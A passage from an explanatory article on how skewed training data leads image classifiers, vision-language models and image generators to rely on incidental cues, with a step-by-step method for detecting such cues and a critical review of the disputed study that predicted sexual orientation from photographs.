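The training for all these models gave extra weight to pictures from small groups. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on their worst group. The experiments therefore show that a large network can lose the benefit of the extra weight, but they don't show that small networks are safe from incidental cues.

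Sagawa and colleagues attribute the effect to memorisation. A large network can fit all its training pictures by learning a rule and memorising the exceptions. Among 1,000 people in the mascara example, a rule based on mascara has 200 exceptions and one based on the iris has 400. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the network will use mascara and memorise the 200 women without it. Those memorised answers do not help it classify a woman without mascara whom it has not seen.

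Simulations supported this account. The researchers put 90% of the examples in groups where the incidental cue matched the label, and made the intended cue much noisier than the incidental one. The best small model misclassified 28.5% of its worst group, compared with about 55% for very large models. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better on their worst group than any small model.

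### The case that scale and pretraining cure it

Most of these experiments trained a network for one narrow task, often on artificial data. Many current systems instead begin with pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large and varied collection before anyone adapts it to a particular task. There are good reasons to expect this to help:

- Varied data can weaken an incidental cue. In the mascara example, an iris cue that is right 60% of the time starts to change decisions once fewer than a third of the women wear mascara.
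- Developers can use augmentation, which means making random changes to the training pictures while keeping their labels. If the training program brightens and darkens pictures at random, overall brightness becomes a much poorer guide to gender.
- A pretrained network already detects many shapes and textures. A complex cue may then need only a small adjustment, which reduces the advantage of simple ones.

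*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the best-known story about dataset bias, argues that the problem is real but exaggerated. In the story, the army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The essay collects many contradictory versions and concludes that the event probably never happened. It also corrects a popular story about a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had trained that classifier badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. These corrections are good reason to distrust the anecdotes, but they do not affect the measured results.

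Each remedy also has limits. Adding more pictures from the same source leaves the proportions unchanged, and Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large collections contain many shortcuts. Augmentation only weakens the cues it alters, so randomly changing the brightness would leave the shape of the lashes intact. Pretraining did not prevent the problem in the iris research, where a network first trained on everyday photographs still relied on make-up. The Waterbirds models also used features from a pretrained network.

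### Models that answer from familiar images

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, are a harder test of the case for scale. Developers build them by combining a language model trained on vast amounts of text with a network that processes images.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested these models on altered images of familiar subjects, such as a bird with three legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

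Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The table compares them with GPT-5, a later model, and Moondream-2B, a much smaller model trained to mark the position of each object it counts.

| Task | Average of five models | GPT-5 | Moondream-2B |
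|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 4.8% | 74.4% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% | 35.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% | 33.3% |

The optical illusions raise the averages because they need only a yes or no answer, so guessing scores 50%. Without them, the five models averaged about 11%.

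In ordinary pictures and text, birds almost always have two legs. A model that infers the number of legs from the kind of animal will nearly always be right in training, and counting the legs in the image would improve its accuracy very little. The mascara rule has the same structure but far more exceptions.

Poor counting alone is unlikely to explain the errors. When the models got the number of legs wrong, 94% of their answers were the animal's usual number, whereas poor counting should produce more scattered mistakes. Removing the background also raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible improved accuracy by less than two points. The perfect score on unaltered pictures does not show that the models can count, because they could have answered from memory.

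Vo and colleagues argue that the image network detects the extra leg and the language model then overrides it. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the output of the image network in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71% and answered "four" for nearly all the five-legged animals.

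This is weaker evidence than the gap implies. An AI image editor added the fifth leg, so the simple classifier may have detected traces of the editing. The complete model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, which suggests that it counts poorly even when it has no familiar answer to default to.

Patterns within an image can influence a model's answers, as memorised facts can. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have seen them in training. When models miscounted the shapes in the odd cell, 56% of their wrong answers still fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

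The researchers compared a smaller and a larger version of two open models and found that size alone did not help. The share of familiar answers rose with size from 58.96% to 72.31% for Pixtral and from 52.56% to 67.94% for Qwen2.5-VL, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. GPT-5 improved on the earlier models, though much of its gain came from the chess pieces. Moondream-2B's results suggest that the kind of training matters more than size, at least for counting legs.

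These scores describe models from 2025, and newer ones may do far better. AnotherWrapper, a website that compares AI models, lists a score of 83.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on a test of the same name. The figure is unconfirmed, and the pictures, questions and scoring may have differed. If they were the same, vision-language models can largely overcome this weakness.

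Even a confirmed score would not explain how the model achieved it. Vo and colleagues made their pictures public, so a later model could have trained on them or on similar ones. Testing that model on new alterations to other subjects would show whether it had learned to use the details of each picture or had only learned to recognise five-legged dogs.

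## How to find the cue a classifier relies on

To show that a classifier relies on an incidental cue, an investigator has to establish that the cue predicts the label in the training pictures and that the classifier uses it. Studying the pictures can establish the first, but the second requires experiments on the trained classifier. The five steps below start with the pictures and end with the classifier.

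### Step 1: Ask who took the pictures, and how

Incidental cues often come from how photographs are taken. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise insects. His team had 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class, and the students he hired photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own bubble patterns. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

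Anyone who knew that the students had photographed one class at a time could have predicted some cue of this kind, though few would have thought of bubbles, because lighting and camera position can also change from day to day. Dietterich advises randomising the shooting order even without knowing what might vary.

Some useful questions are:

- Did the pictures of different classes come from different places, people or cameras?
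- Did the photographers work through one class at a time?
- Did anyone add something to certain pictures, such as a label, a ruler or a pen mark?

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* has examples of cues a classifier can rely on. In 2016, Wu and Zhang claimed to recognise criminals from identity photographs. The criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, but most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A classifier could do well just by telling the two kinds of portrait apart. Rulers can be a cue in pictures of skin lesions, because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them.

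If the source of each picture is recorded, a quick test is to hold out everything from one source. In a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, entrants had to identify fish in pictures from cameras on fishing boats. Shperber (2017), who took part, reports in *What I've learned from Kaggle's fisheries competition* that a standard pretrained network scored about 99% on a random held-out test. It did barely better than guessing when Shperber and a partner instead held out all the pictures from one boat. Pictures from the same boat looked much alike, and the boat predicted the species.

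The early scores turned out to be misleading. Kaggle first ranked entrants on about 1,000 pictures, and the leader's average cross-entropy loss was around 0.2, equivalent to giving the right species a probability of about 0.82. The final ranking used a further 12,000 pictures, and the winner's loss was 1.06, equivalent to a probability of about 0.35. A sample entry that the organisers had published at the start came 30th out of roughly 300. Boats may not explain the whole change, since Shperber also thought the first 1,000 pictures were very unrepresentative.

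A large drop on a held-out source shows that the classifier depended on something shared by pictures from the same source, but it does not identify what. In the fish contest, some pictures were nearly identical, so part of the 99% was probably leakage. A new boat also has a different deck and different light, which could confuse even a classifier that uses only the fish. One way to measure the leakage is to keep each group of near-identical pictures together in either the training or the test set, while letting every boat appear in both.

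### Step 2: Label the suspected cue and count

Once there is a suspect, people can go through the pictures, or a random sample of them, and mark whether the cue is present. Kuehlkamp and colleagues did this for make-up. With the round numbers used earlier, the count for 100 people would be:

| | Mascara | No mascara |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 20 |
| Men | 0 | 50 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reduces such a table to one number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relation. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

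MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here it is 1,500 / √5,250,000, or about 0.65. The table is still worth keeping because it shows a difference between the two columns that the single number doesn't. Everyone with mascara is a woman, but so are more than a quarter of the people without it.

Some image collections already have labels for many possible cues. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has labels for 80 kinds of object. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the list of objects in each COCO picture to predict whether the caption described a man or a woman. Its AUC was 75.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of a man, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest signs of a woman.

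The skew extended beyond those objects. With only ten objects chosen at random, the AUC was still 58.0%. Investigators who check only the most obvious cues can therefore miss many weaker ones that add up.

The next task is to fill in the same table with the classifier's accuracy for each group. As in the mascara case, low accuracy on one group may point to a cue, but other problems can produce the same pattern. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, give three possible reasons why a classifier might fail on land birds pictured over water:

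- It uses the whole background.
- It uses one object in the background, such as a boat.
- It uses the bird, but the land birds over water are mostly in flight, and it has not learned to recognise them in that pose.

Only the first two involve a background cue. Group accuracies cannot tell the three apart, and they may need different remedies.

### Step 3: Run cue-only tests

Someone has to label a cue before it can be counted. A cue-only test, like the one with occlusion masks in the iris research, also works for cues that are hard to label, such as a picture's overall colour.

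Meister and colleagues ran a whole series of these tests on COCO:

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% |
| Person's shape in white on black | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
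| White rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |
| Chance | 50.0% |

The researchers could explain many of these results by how people appeared in the pictures. Men were more often small figures playing sport on grass, while women were more often standing still and close to the camera. On average, women filled 18% of the picture and men 13%.

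A cue-only test is reliable only to the extent that it removes all other cues. Covering a person's exact shape hides the face and clothes but leaves the outline visible. Replacing that mask with a rectangle lowered the AUC from 79.6% to 70.8%. The rectangle still shows the person's size and position, which alone give an AUC of 58.0%.

Comparing two versions of the same picture can isolate a cue more cleanly. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was about 62% in colour and 52% in grey, so nearly all the usable information at that size was in the colours.

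These scores show how much information about the label each cue contains, but not how much a classifier trained on whole pictures uses it, because each row of the table comes from a separate classifier. The background alone gives an AUC of 70.8%, but adding it to a visible person raises the AUC by only 0.7 points. A classifier trained on whole pictures might largely ignore the background, or it might use the background where the person's appearance would have worked equally well.

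The skew was also similar in OpenImages, another large collection. A classifier trained on COCO backgrounds, with rectangles over the people, scored 60.7% on OpenImages, close to the 63.3% of a classifier trained on OpenImages. Testing a COCO classifier on OpenImages would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it relies on the background, even though different people collected the two datasets.

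### Step 4: Make counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit tests the trained classifier directly. The investigator changes one feature of a picture, leaves the rest alone and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and edited versions. If the output changes, the classifier depends on something the edit altered. It is difficult to make sure the edit altered only the suspected cue.

An early example is *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* by Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014). They collected before-and-after pictures from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women to look like men. They then cropped the pictures to the face and ran them through three gender classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier gave the person's original gender.

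| Classifier | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 68.3% | 6.7% | 100.0% | 39.1% |
| AdaBoost, using pixel comparisons | 78.3% | 30.0% | 53.1% | 9.4% |
| OpenBR, a public toolkit | 55.0% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 46.9% |

Make-up clearly changed the answers, but we can't tell from the study which part of it mattered. The men wore mascara, eye shadow and lipstick, as well as foundation that hid traces of a beard. The women reduced the contrast around their eyes and lips, shaded their noses and drew on moustaches and beards. A classifier that ignored mascara and relied on facial hair could therefore have changed its answers too. The lighting and resolution of the pictures also varied.

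In the "before" columns, the commercial product correctly labelled every picture of a woman, so it did not treat a lack of heavy make-up as a sign of a man. Part of that perfect score may come from a general tendency to label pictures "female", since the product also mislabelled almost a third of the pictures of men. Without the "before" columns, a reader could mistake this tendency for an effect of the make-up.

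Changing one thing at a time gives clearer results. In a separate study of age estimates, Chen and colleagues used pictures of 51 women with lipstick alone, eye make-up alone or full make-up added by software. Comparing these versions separates the effect of lipstick from that of eye make-up.

Digital editing can leave traces that a network detects, as may have happened with the five-legged animals. A generative editor can also change more than the investigator asked for. If it was trained on pictures in which lipstick tends to appear with long hair and a narrow jaw, a request for lipstick may change the hair and jaw too.

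Subtracting the original picture from the edited one shows which pixels changed. A control edit uses the same software to change something that should not matter. If that also changes the answer, the classifier may be responding to the editing. Physically changing the subject instead of editing the picture sometimes avoids this problem. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019) that compared pictures of skin lesions before and after someone had highlighted them with a purple marker. The marker made a commercial classifier more likely to label the lesions malignant.

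An unchanged answer after an edit is weaker evidence than a changed one. The classifier may use several cues for the same label, so removing one makes no visible difference. It may also have become less confident without changing its decision. Investigators should therefore record the probabilities, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the label the same but shows that the cue mattered.

### Step 5: Look at saliency maps

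Saliency maps can point to a cue that nobody suspected, as they did with Dietterich's bubbles. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses the output of a late layer in a convolutional network. This output is a stack of coarse grids, each showing where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. The program calculates how strongly the score for a label responds to each grid and uses the answers as weights:

map = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …,

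where A₁ is the first grid and w₁ is its weight. Enlarging the result to the size of the picture gives a heat map. Another method, LIME, hides patches of the picture and estimates from the changes in the output which patches mattered.

Maps can help people notice an obvious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who introduced LIME, tested it on the deliberately bad wolf-and-snow classifier. After seeing the LIME explanations, almost all participants identified snow as a cue, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially. This was a favourable test, though, because snow is easy to see and name.

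Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found an accidental cue in the PASCAL benchmark. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the pictures. A neural network tested on the same collection used the horse itself, although it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. A cue found in one classifier is therefore worth checking for in another, but the second may not use it, even if both learned from the same pictures.

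A heat map is more convincing when an edit to the image confirms it. Henderson and Rothe (2017) checked one this way, using a picture of a tank. The map highlighted the tank, and covering its treads affected the classifier's answer, while covering the sky did not.

#### Measuring the overlap between maps

Looking at a few maps invites cherry-picking, so Serianni and colleagues devised a score, Attention-IoU, that summarises maps over a whole test set. It compares a classifier's map with another map, or with a mask that marks the correct region. The method first scales both maps, M and N, so that their values add up to 1. The score is then

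Σ MᵢNᵢ / Σ ((Mᵢ + Nᵢ)/2)²,

where the sums run over all positions i. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. In a picture with only two positions, a map split equally between them and a map entirely on one of them score 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

The researchers first tried the score on Waterbirds, where they could control how often the background matched the bird, and trained 20 networks at each setting. As the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy fell by about three-quarters and the overlap by about two-fifths, so the score tracks the bias but doesn't measure its size, although the researchers describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

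They then trained networks to recognise the 40 labelled features in CelebA, such as lipstick or blond hair, and compared the map for each feature with the map for "male". The lipstick map had the highest overlap, 0.94, and covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. This suggests the network was partly detecting gender and inferring lipstick from it. The network's predictions for lipstick and "male" were also strongly related (absolute MCC of 0.88).

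#### Where maps mislead

The map for eyeglasses had a misleadingly high overlap of 0.86 with the map for "male", although the predictions for the two were only weakly related. To investigate, the researchers trained separate networks to recognise men in pictures with glasses and in pictures without. In the pictures with glasses, the map for "male" moved mainly to the mouth. So the original network had probably been using the eyes to recognise men and the frames, which are in the same place as the eyes, to recognise glasses.

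Every method that shows only location has this weakness. A map centred on the eye cannot show whether the network used iris texture or mascara, and a map centred on an animal cannot show whether it used the animal's shape or colour. Some cues, such as overall brightness, have no particular location. Grad-CAM's coarse grids also blur small details, so a thin line of eyeliner may be hard to distinguish from the iris beside it.

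A saliency map that highlights the correct object doesn't prove that the classifier uses the intended cue. A map that highlights the background is a better sign of a problem, but confirming it still requires editing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

#### Searching for unlabelled cues

Automatic methods try to find cues without a person having to suggest one first. Serianni and colleagues cite programs that look for groups in unlabelled data, and others that use vision-language models to identify features missing from the labels. These methods produce candidate cues, which still need testing.

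The researchers' own experiment suggested that a cue was missing from CelebA's labels. Blond hair and wavy hair were similarly correlated with gender, but the map for blond hair overlapped more with the map for "male" (0.72, compared with 0.65 for wavy hair). The researchers then changed the proportions of men and women in the training data, keeping its size constant. When they weakened the correlation between wavy hair and gender, the overlap between the maps fell, but when they did the same for blond hair, the overlap hardly changed.

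They suggest that a hidden feature connects blond hair and gender, but they did not identify it. It might be a reasonable cue, such as eyebrow colour, which often goes with hair colour. A network that used eyebrow colour would focus on a part of the face that also helps to recognise men. An edit that changed only the eyebrows could test this. The experiment shows that a method can detect a gap in the labels, but we can't tell from one unexplained case how often it would find a real problem.

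### A disputed case: sexual orientation from photographs

In 2017, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University and Yilun Wang claimed that a classifier could tell gay from straight people by their faces. They used 35,326 pictures from a US dating website, all of white people. A network that had already learned to recognise individuals turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler classifier learned to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier identified which was which 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. With five pictures of each person, the scores rose to 91% and 83%.

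Wang and Kosinski argued that part of the difference was in face shape. They linked it to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features. Critics mainly dispute this explanation, since the pictures clearly contained some information about orientation.

#### The reply about grooming

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov thought that grooming and photography could explain the result. For their essay, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, including whether they wore glasses or eyeshadow. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did, gay men wore glasses more often than straight men did, and young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men.

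They then tried to predict women's orientation from the answers alone. A rule that picked the woman without eyeshadow as the lesbian, and guessed when both women gave the same answer, was right 63% of the time. A simple classifier that also used the answers to six more questions, about make-up, hair length, lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, was right 70% of the time, almost the same as the 71% from photographs.

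This is a kind of cue-only test that uses survey answers instead of pictures. It shows that habits contain enough information to match the photographic classifier's score for women, but not that the classifier used them. The survey also covered different people from the photographs, and the essay gives no corresponding figure for men, for whom the photographic classifier did better.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also suggested that differences in camera angle could look like differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Based on composite faces, they argued that straight men tend to hold the camera lower and straight women higher, but did not measure the angles in the original pictures.

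#### What a replication found

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work with 20,910 pictures from dating websites, without limiting them by race or country, and tested several of the proposed cues.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Positions and shapes of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| Highly blurred picture | 63% | 72% |

A classifier using blurred pictures scored within about five points of the neural network for both sexes. Blurring removes most facial detail but leaves the main colours of the face and its immediate background. Those colours may reflect make-up, a tan, lighting or the quality of the camera. So the classifier achieved most of the network's margin over chance with very little detail of facial structure.

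Other results count against the critics' explanations. Leuner found no correlation between head pose and orientation, which weakens the argument about camera angles. The models could still predict orientation when the study controlled for facial hair and glasses. Leuner also ran the models on portraits in which the critics had varied their make-up, glasses, facial hair and the camera angle, and the predicted orientation did not change.

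That last test is a counterfactual edit, but it involved only a few people and changed several features at once. The predicted probability could also have changed without changing the label. The model that used blurred images is much stronger evidence that superficial features can predict orientation, although it does not show that the neural network relied on them. Leuner did not determine how much of the prediction came from facial structure and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

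#### The original researchers' response

In a response last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, accept that gay and straight people in their pictures differed in grooming. Lesbians wore less eye make-up, for example, and were more likely to wear baseball caps. They still maintain that face shape also differed, and they give several reasons:

- Their network had learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, which should favour features that stay the same.
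- The classifier did about as well on profile pictures from Facebook.
- Heat maps showed that it used the face and ignored the background.
- The outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

The first three do little to rule out grooming as the explanation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the same recognition network's outputs also reveal smiles and head pose, so it does not record only permanent features. People also choose their own Facebook pictures, and may wear the same make-up or glasses in them. The heat maps cannot separate grooming from permanent features, because make-up, beards and glasses are all on the face.

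The outline of the face is the best evidence for a difference in face shape because eye make-up cannot change it, although expression, camera angle and a beard could. Leuner's finding on head pose makes camera angle a less likely explanation, but it comes from a different set of images.

Kosinski and Wang also argue that their results are credible because they fit prenatal hormone theory. They describe gay men's faces as more feminine and lesbians' faces as more masculine on average, but differences in grooming could produce the same impression, so the fit does little to separate the explanations. They also cite two independent replications, one by Leuner and one published in 2022 by a different researcher named Wang. A replication can confirm that orientation is predictable from such pictures without confirming why.

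A better test would use photographs of people with neutral expressions, covered hair, and no make-up, glasses or beards, all taken with the same camera, lighting and pose. If a classifier could still predict sexual orientation for people who were not in its training data, face shape would be a more convincing explanation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that human judges do no better than chance on well-controlled photographs, but a classifier might detect differences that people miss.

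The source of the signal matters less for privacy. Kosinski and Wang point out that people choose much of their grooming without thinking about it, so a system that used only grooming could still reveal their sexual orientation. Make-up is incidental to a claim about bone structure, but a system built to guess orientation from profile pictures could use it.

The danger of such guesses also depends on how common each group is. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, criticise studies of this kind for removing the social context. Leuner, citing Gelman, adds that the classifier would need to be very accurate to be useful on the general population, because gay people are a minority. Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men their classifier rated most likely to be gay, 53 were straight and 47 were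 gay, almost seven times as many gay men as a random choice would give.

### How to interpret the results

A result can have several explanations, so the most useful next step is often a test that distinguishes between them.

| Result | What it implies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is much more common in one class | A classifier could use it | Compare accuracy across groups |
| Accuracy is low where the cue and label do not match as usual | The classifier may use the cue, or that group may be harder | Edit the cue |
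| Accuracy collapses on a held-out source | The classifier depends on something shared within each source, or the new source is unfamiliar | Remove near-duplicates and compare the sources |
| The cue alone predicts the label | The cue is informative, but the full classifier may not use it | Edit the cue in whole pictures |
| Editing the cue changes the output and a control edit does not | The classifier probably uses the cue | Check that the edit changed nothing else |
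| Editing the cue changes nothing | The classifier may ignore the cue, or have others that lead to the same answer | Check the probabilities and edit several cues together |
| The map highlights the background | The classifier may use a background cue | Cover or replace that area |
| The map highlights the right object | The classifier may still use an incidental cue in the same place | Change the object's colour, texture and shape separately |

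## How skewed data leads image generators to odd pictures

Unlike a classifier, a generator has to draw everything in the picture, including what the prompt does not mention. A skew in its training data can therefore show up as a fish with human fingers, or a watch that reads ten past ten whatever time the user asks for. Several mechanisms produce these oddities.

### Details the prompt leaves open

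An image generator given the prompt "a photo of a woman" has to draw her lashes with or without mascara, even though the prompt doesn't specify which. During training, it learns which pictures tend to go with which captions. If 60% of the training pictures captioned "woman" show mascara, a perfectly trained generator with no further adjustment would draw mascara about 60% of the time. Each picture would look ordinary, and the skew would be visible only across many pictures.

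*Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) gives an example from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. In a collection of celebrity portraits, a smaller share of men than women smiled, and the generated faces had a similar imbalance.

Image generators do not always reproduce traits as often as they occur in the training data. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compares how often traits occur in training pictures and in the output of generators that take no prompt. The frequencies shifted more in BigGAN, a large GAN, than in diffusion models, even though the two types had similar scores for image quality. Part of the shift may come from the classifier used to count the traits. Traits were more sensitive to shifts when many pictures fell near the classifier's boundary between "yes" and "no".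 A difference of a few percentage points between training data and output is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the generator.

### Objects that appear together

ImageNet has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish. The blog AI Weirdness describes how researchers at the University of Tübingen trained a classifier and checked which pixels mattered most for "tench". Those pixels showed human fingertips against a green background, because most of the tench pictures were of people holding up their catch.

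BigGAN also learned from ImageNet. Its pictures of tench show speckled green bodies with no clear head or tail, held by men with far too many fingers, and the men are more distinct than the fish.

A classifier should be able to recognise a tench in a river, so the fingers are an incidental cue for it. A generator that draws the fingers is accurately reproducing the pictures it was trained to imitate. The result is odd only because a user who asks for a tench wants a fish, while the training data used the label "tench" for pictures of a person with a tench.

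A generator can also leave out the object it is supposed to show. BigGAN's pictures for "microphone" have dramatic stage lighting and human shapes, but many contain nothing like a microphone, which often took up only a tiny part of the training picture. Some of its pictures for "football helmet" show bareheaded people, and wrong labels may be the cause, according to the blog. The symptom is the same, so an investigator would have to check the training pictures to see whether the object was small or absent.

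### Framing

Some skews come from the way developers prepare pictures for training. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes one in Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models. Earlier versions sometimes cut off part of the subject. For example, when asked for a cat dressed as Napoleon, they drew one without the top of its head.

Training programs need all the pictures in a batch to be the same size. A typical program shrinks each picture until its shorter side fits, then keeps a randomly chosen section along the longer side. In a tall portrait, this can cut off the subject's head, so the model learns from a badly cropped picture even though the original was framed properly.

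To fix this, Podell and colleagues gave the new model two extra numbers with each training picture, the number of pixels cut from the top and the number cut from the left. When they set both numbers to zero for new pictures, the subjects came out centred. Other values brought the cropping back. Because changing these numbers changed the framing, this is good evidence that the cropped training pictures caused the problem.

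In the training data for Stable Diffusion XL, 39% of the pictures had a side shorter than 256 pixels. Discarding them would have wasted data, and enlarging them could have taught the model to draw blurry pictures. The researchers instead gave the model each picture's original size during training. Users could then get a sharper picture by specifying a larger "original" size.

### Edits that change more than the user asked

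Many generators represent a face as a list of numbers, called its code, and can turn a code back into a picture. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) edited smiles using a "smile vector", the average code of smiling faces minus the average code of unsmiling ones. Adding this vector to a face's code should produce a smile, and subtracting it should remove one.

In practice, removing a smile also made faces look more male. The vector came from CelebA, where, by White's counts, about 53% of the women smile but only 40% of the men. Women therefore make up 65% of the smiling faces and 52% of the others. If gender and smiling affect the code separately, the vector works out as

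smile vector = effect of smiling + 0.13 × (average woman − average man).

Subtracting the smile vector removes the smile and also moves the face 13% of the way from the average woman towards the average man. Adding it has the opposite effect, and exaggerating the smile also exaggerates the change in gender.

White repeated some of the pictures so that smiling was equally common among men and women, then recalculated the vector, and the gender change disappeared. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) similarly balanced smiling and gender before calculating vectors for other traits.

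The size of the effect probably varies between models. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) also calculated vectors from CelebA, and its smile vector had almost no correlation with most other traits. But its "attractive" vector correlated strongly and positively with the make-up vector, and negatively with the "male" vector. Using it to make a face more attractive would probably have added make-up as well.

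White found another unwanted change that came from the labellers. A vector meant to remove blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because people were more likely to mark dark pictures as blurry. CelebA has no brightness labels, so White could not balance the data for brightness. Instead, White blurred a large set of pictures with software and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each original and its copy had the same lighting, so the new vector did not include a change in brightness.

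Current editors, which usually take written instructions, do not always fail on unusual combinations. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested 17 facial-hair instructions, such as adding a pencil moustache, on both men and women. Two models did worse on women in the CelebA dataset, but the results showed no clear overall trend in favour of men. These results cover only how well the editors carried out the instructions. An editor could add a convincing moustache and still make the rest of a woman's face more masculine.

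### How guidance sharpens a skew

Guidance makes a picture fit its prompt more closely, usually at the cost of variety. In the most common form, classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler, the program that runs these steps, then combines the two:

prediction used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt).

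At w = 1, the sampler uses the prediction made with the prompt, without changing it. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Podell and colleagues used a strength of 8 for their comparison pictures.

In an idealised version, the probability of drawing picture x for prompt c is proportional to

p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w),

where p(x|c) is its probability given the prompt and p(x) its probability without one. At w = 3 this is p(x|c)³ / p(x)², so a picture gains if the prompt makes it more likely and loses if the prompt makes it less likely.

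Suppose that 60% of the pictures captioned "woman" show mascara, compared with 30% of all pictures. At a strength of 3, and ignoring all other differences between the pictures, the weights are:

- with mascara: 0.6³ / 0.3² = 2.40
- without mascara: 0.4³ / 0.7² = 0.13

The share with mascara is 2.40 / 2.53, or about 95%. The table compares this with glasses, assuming glasses appear in 20% of the pictures captioned "woman" and 30% of all pictures.

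| Guidance strength | Women with mascara | Women with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 13% |
| 3 | 95% | 8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 3% |

Guidance therefore increases traits that are more common with the prompt than without it, which are not necessarily the most common traits. At a guidance strength of 3, a trait found in 60% of the pictures for a prompt but 80% of all pictures would fall to 17%, while a trait equally common in both groups would not change.

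*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in real models, where guidance changed the mix of people less when the mix was already similar with and without the prompt.

Guidance can also weaken a skew. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) describes generators trained on handwritten digits, with each digit usually in its own colour. Under strong guidance, the digits 0 to 5 became more strongly paired with their usual colours, as expected. But 6 to 8 appeared in theirs less often than they should have, and 9 never did.

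Kim and colleagues divide a generator's total bias into model bias and guidance bias. Model bias is the gap between the desired share and the share at a reference guidance strength. Guidance bias is the further change when the user picks a different strength. If the desired share of women with mascara were 40%, the example above would have 20 points of model bias and, at a strength of 3, another 35 points of guidance bias. The skew of FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model, grew as guidance got stronger. A version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had corrected at one strength drifted from its target at other strengths.

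#### Why real samplers only approximate the formula

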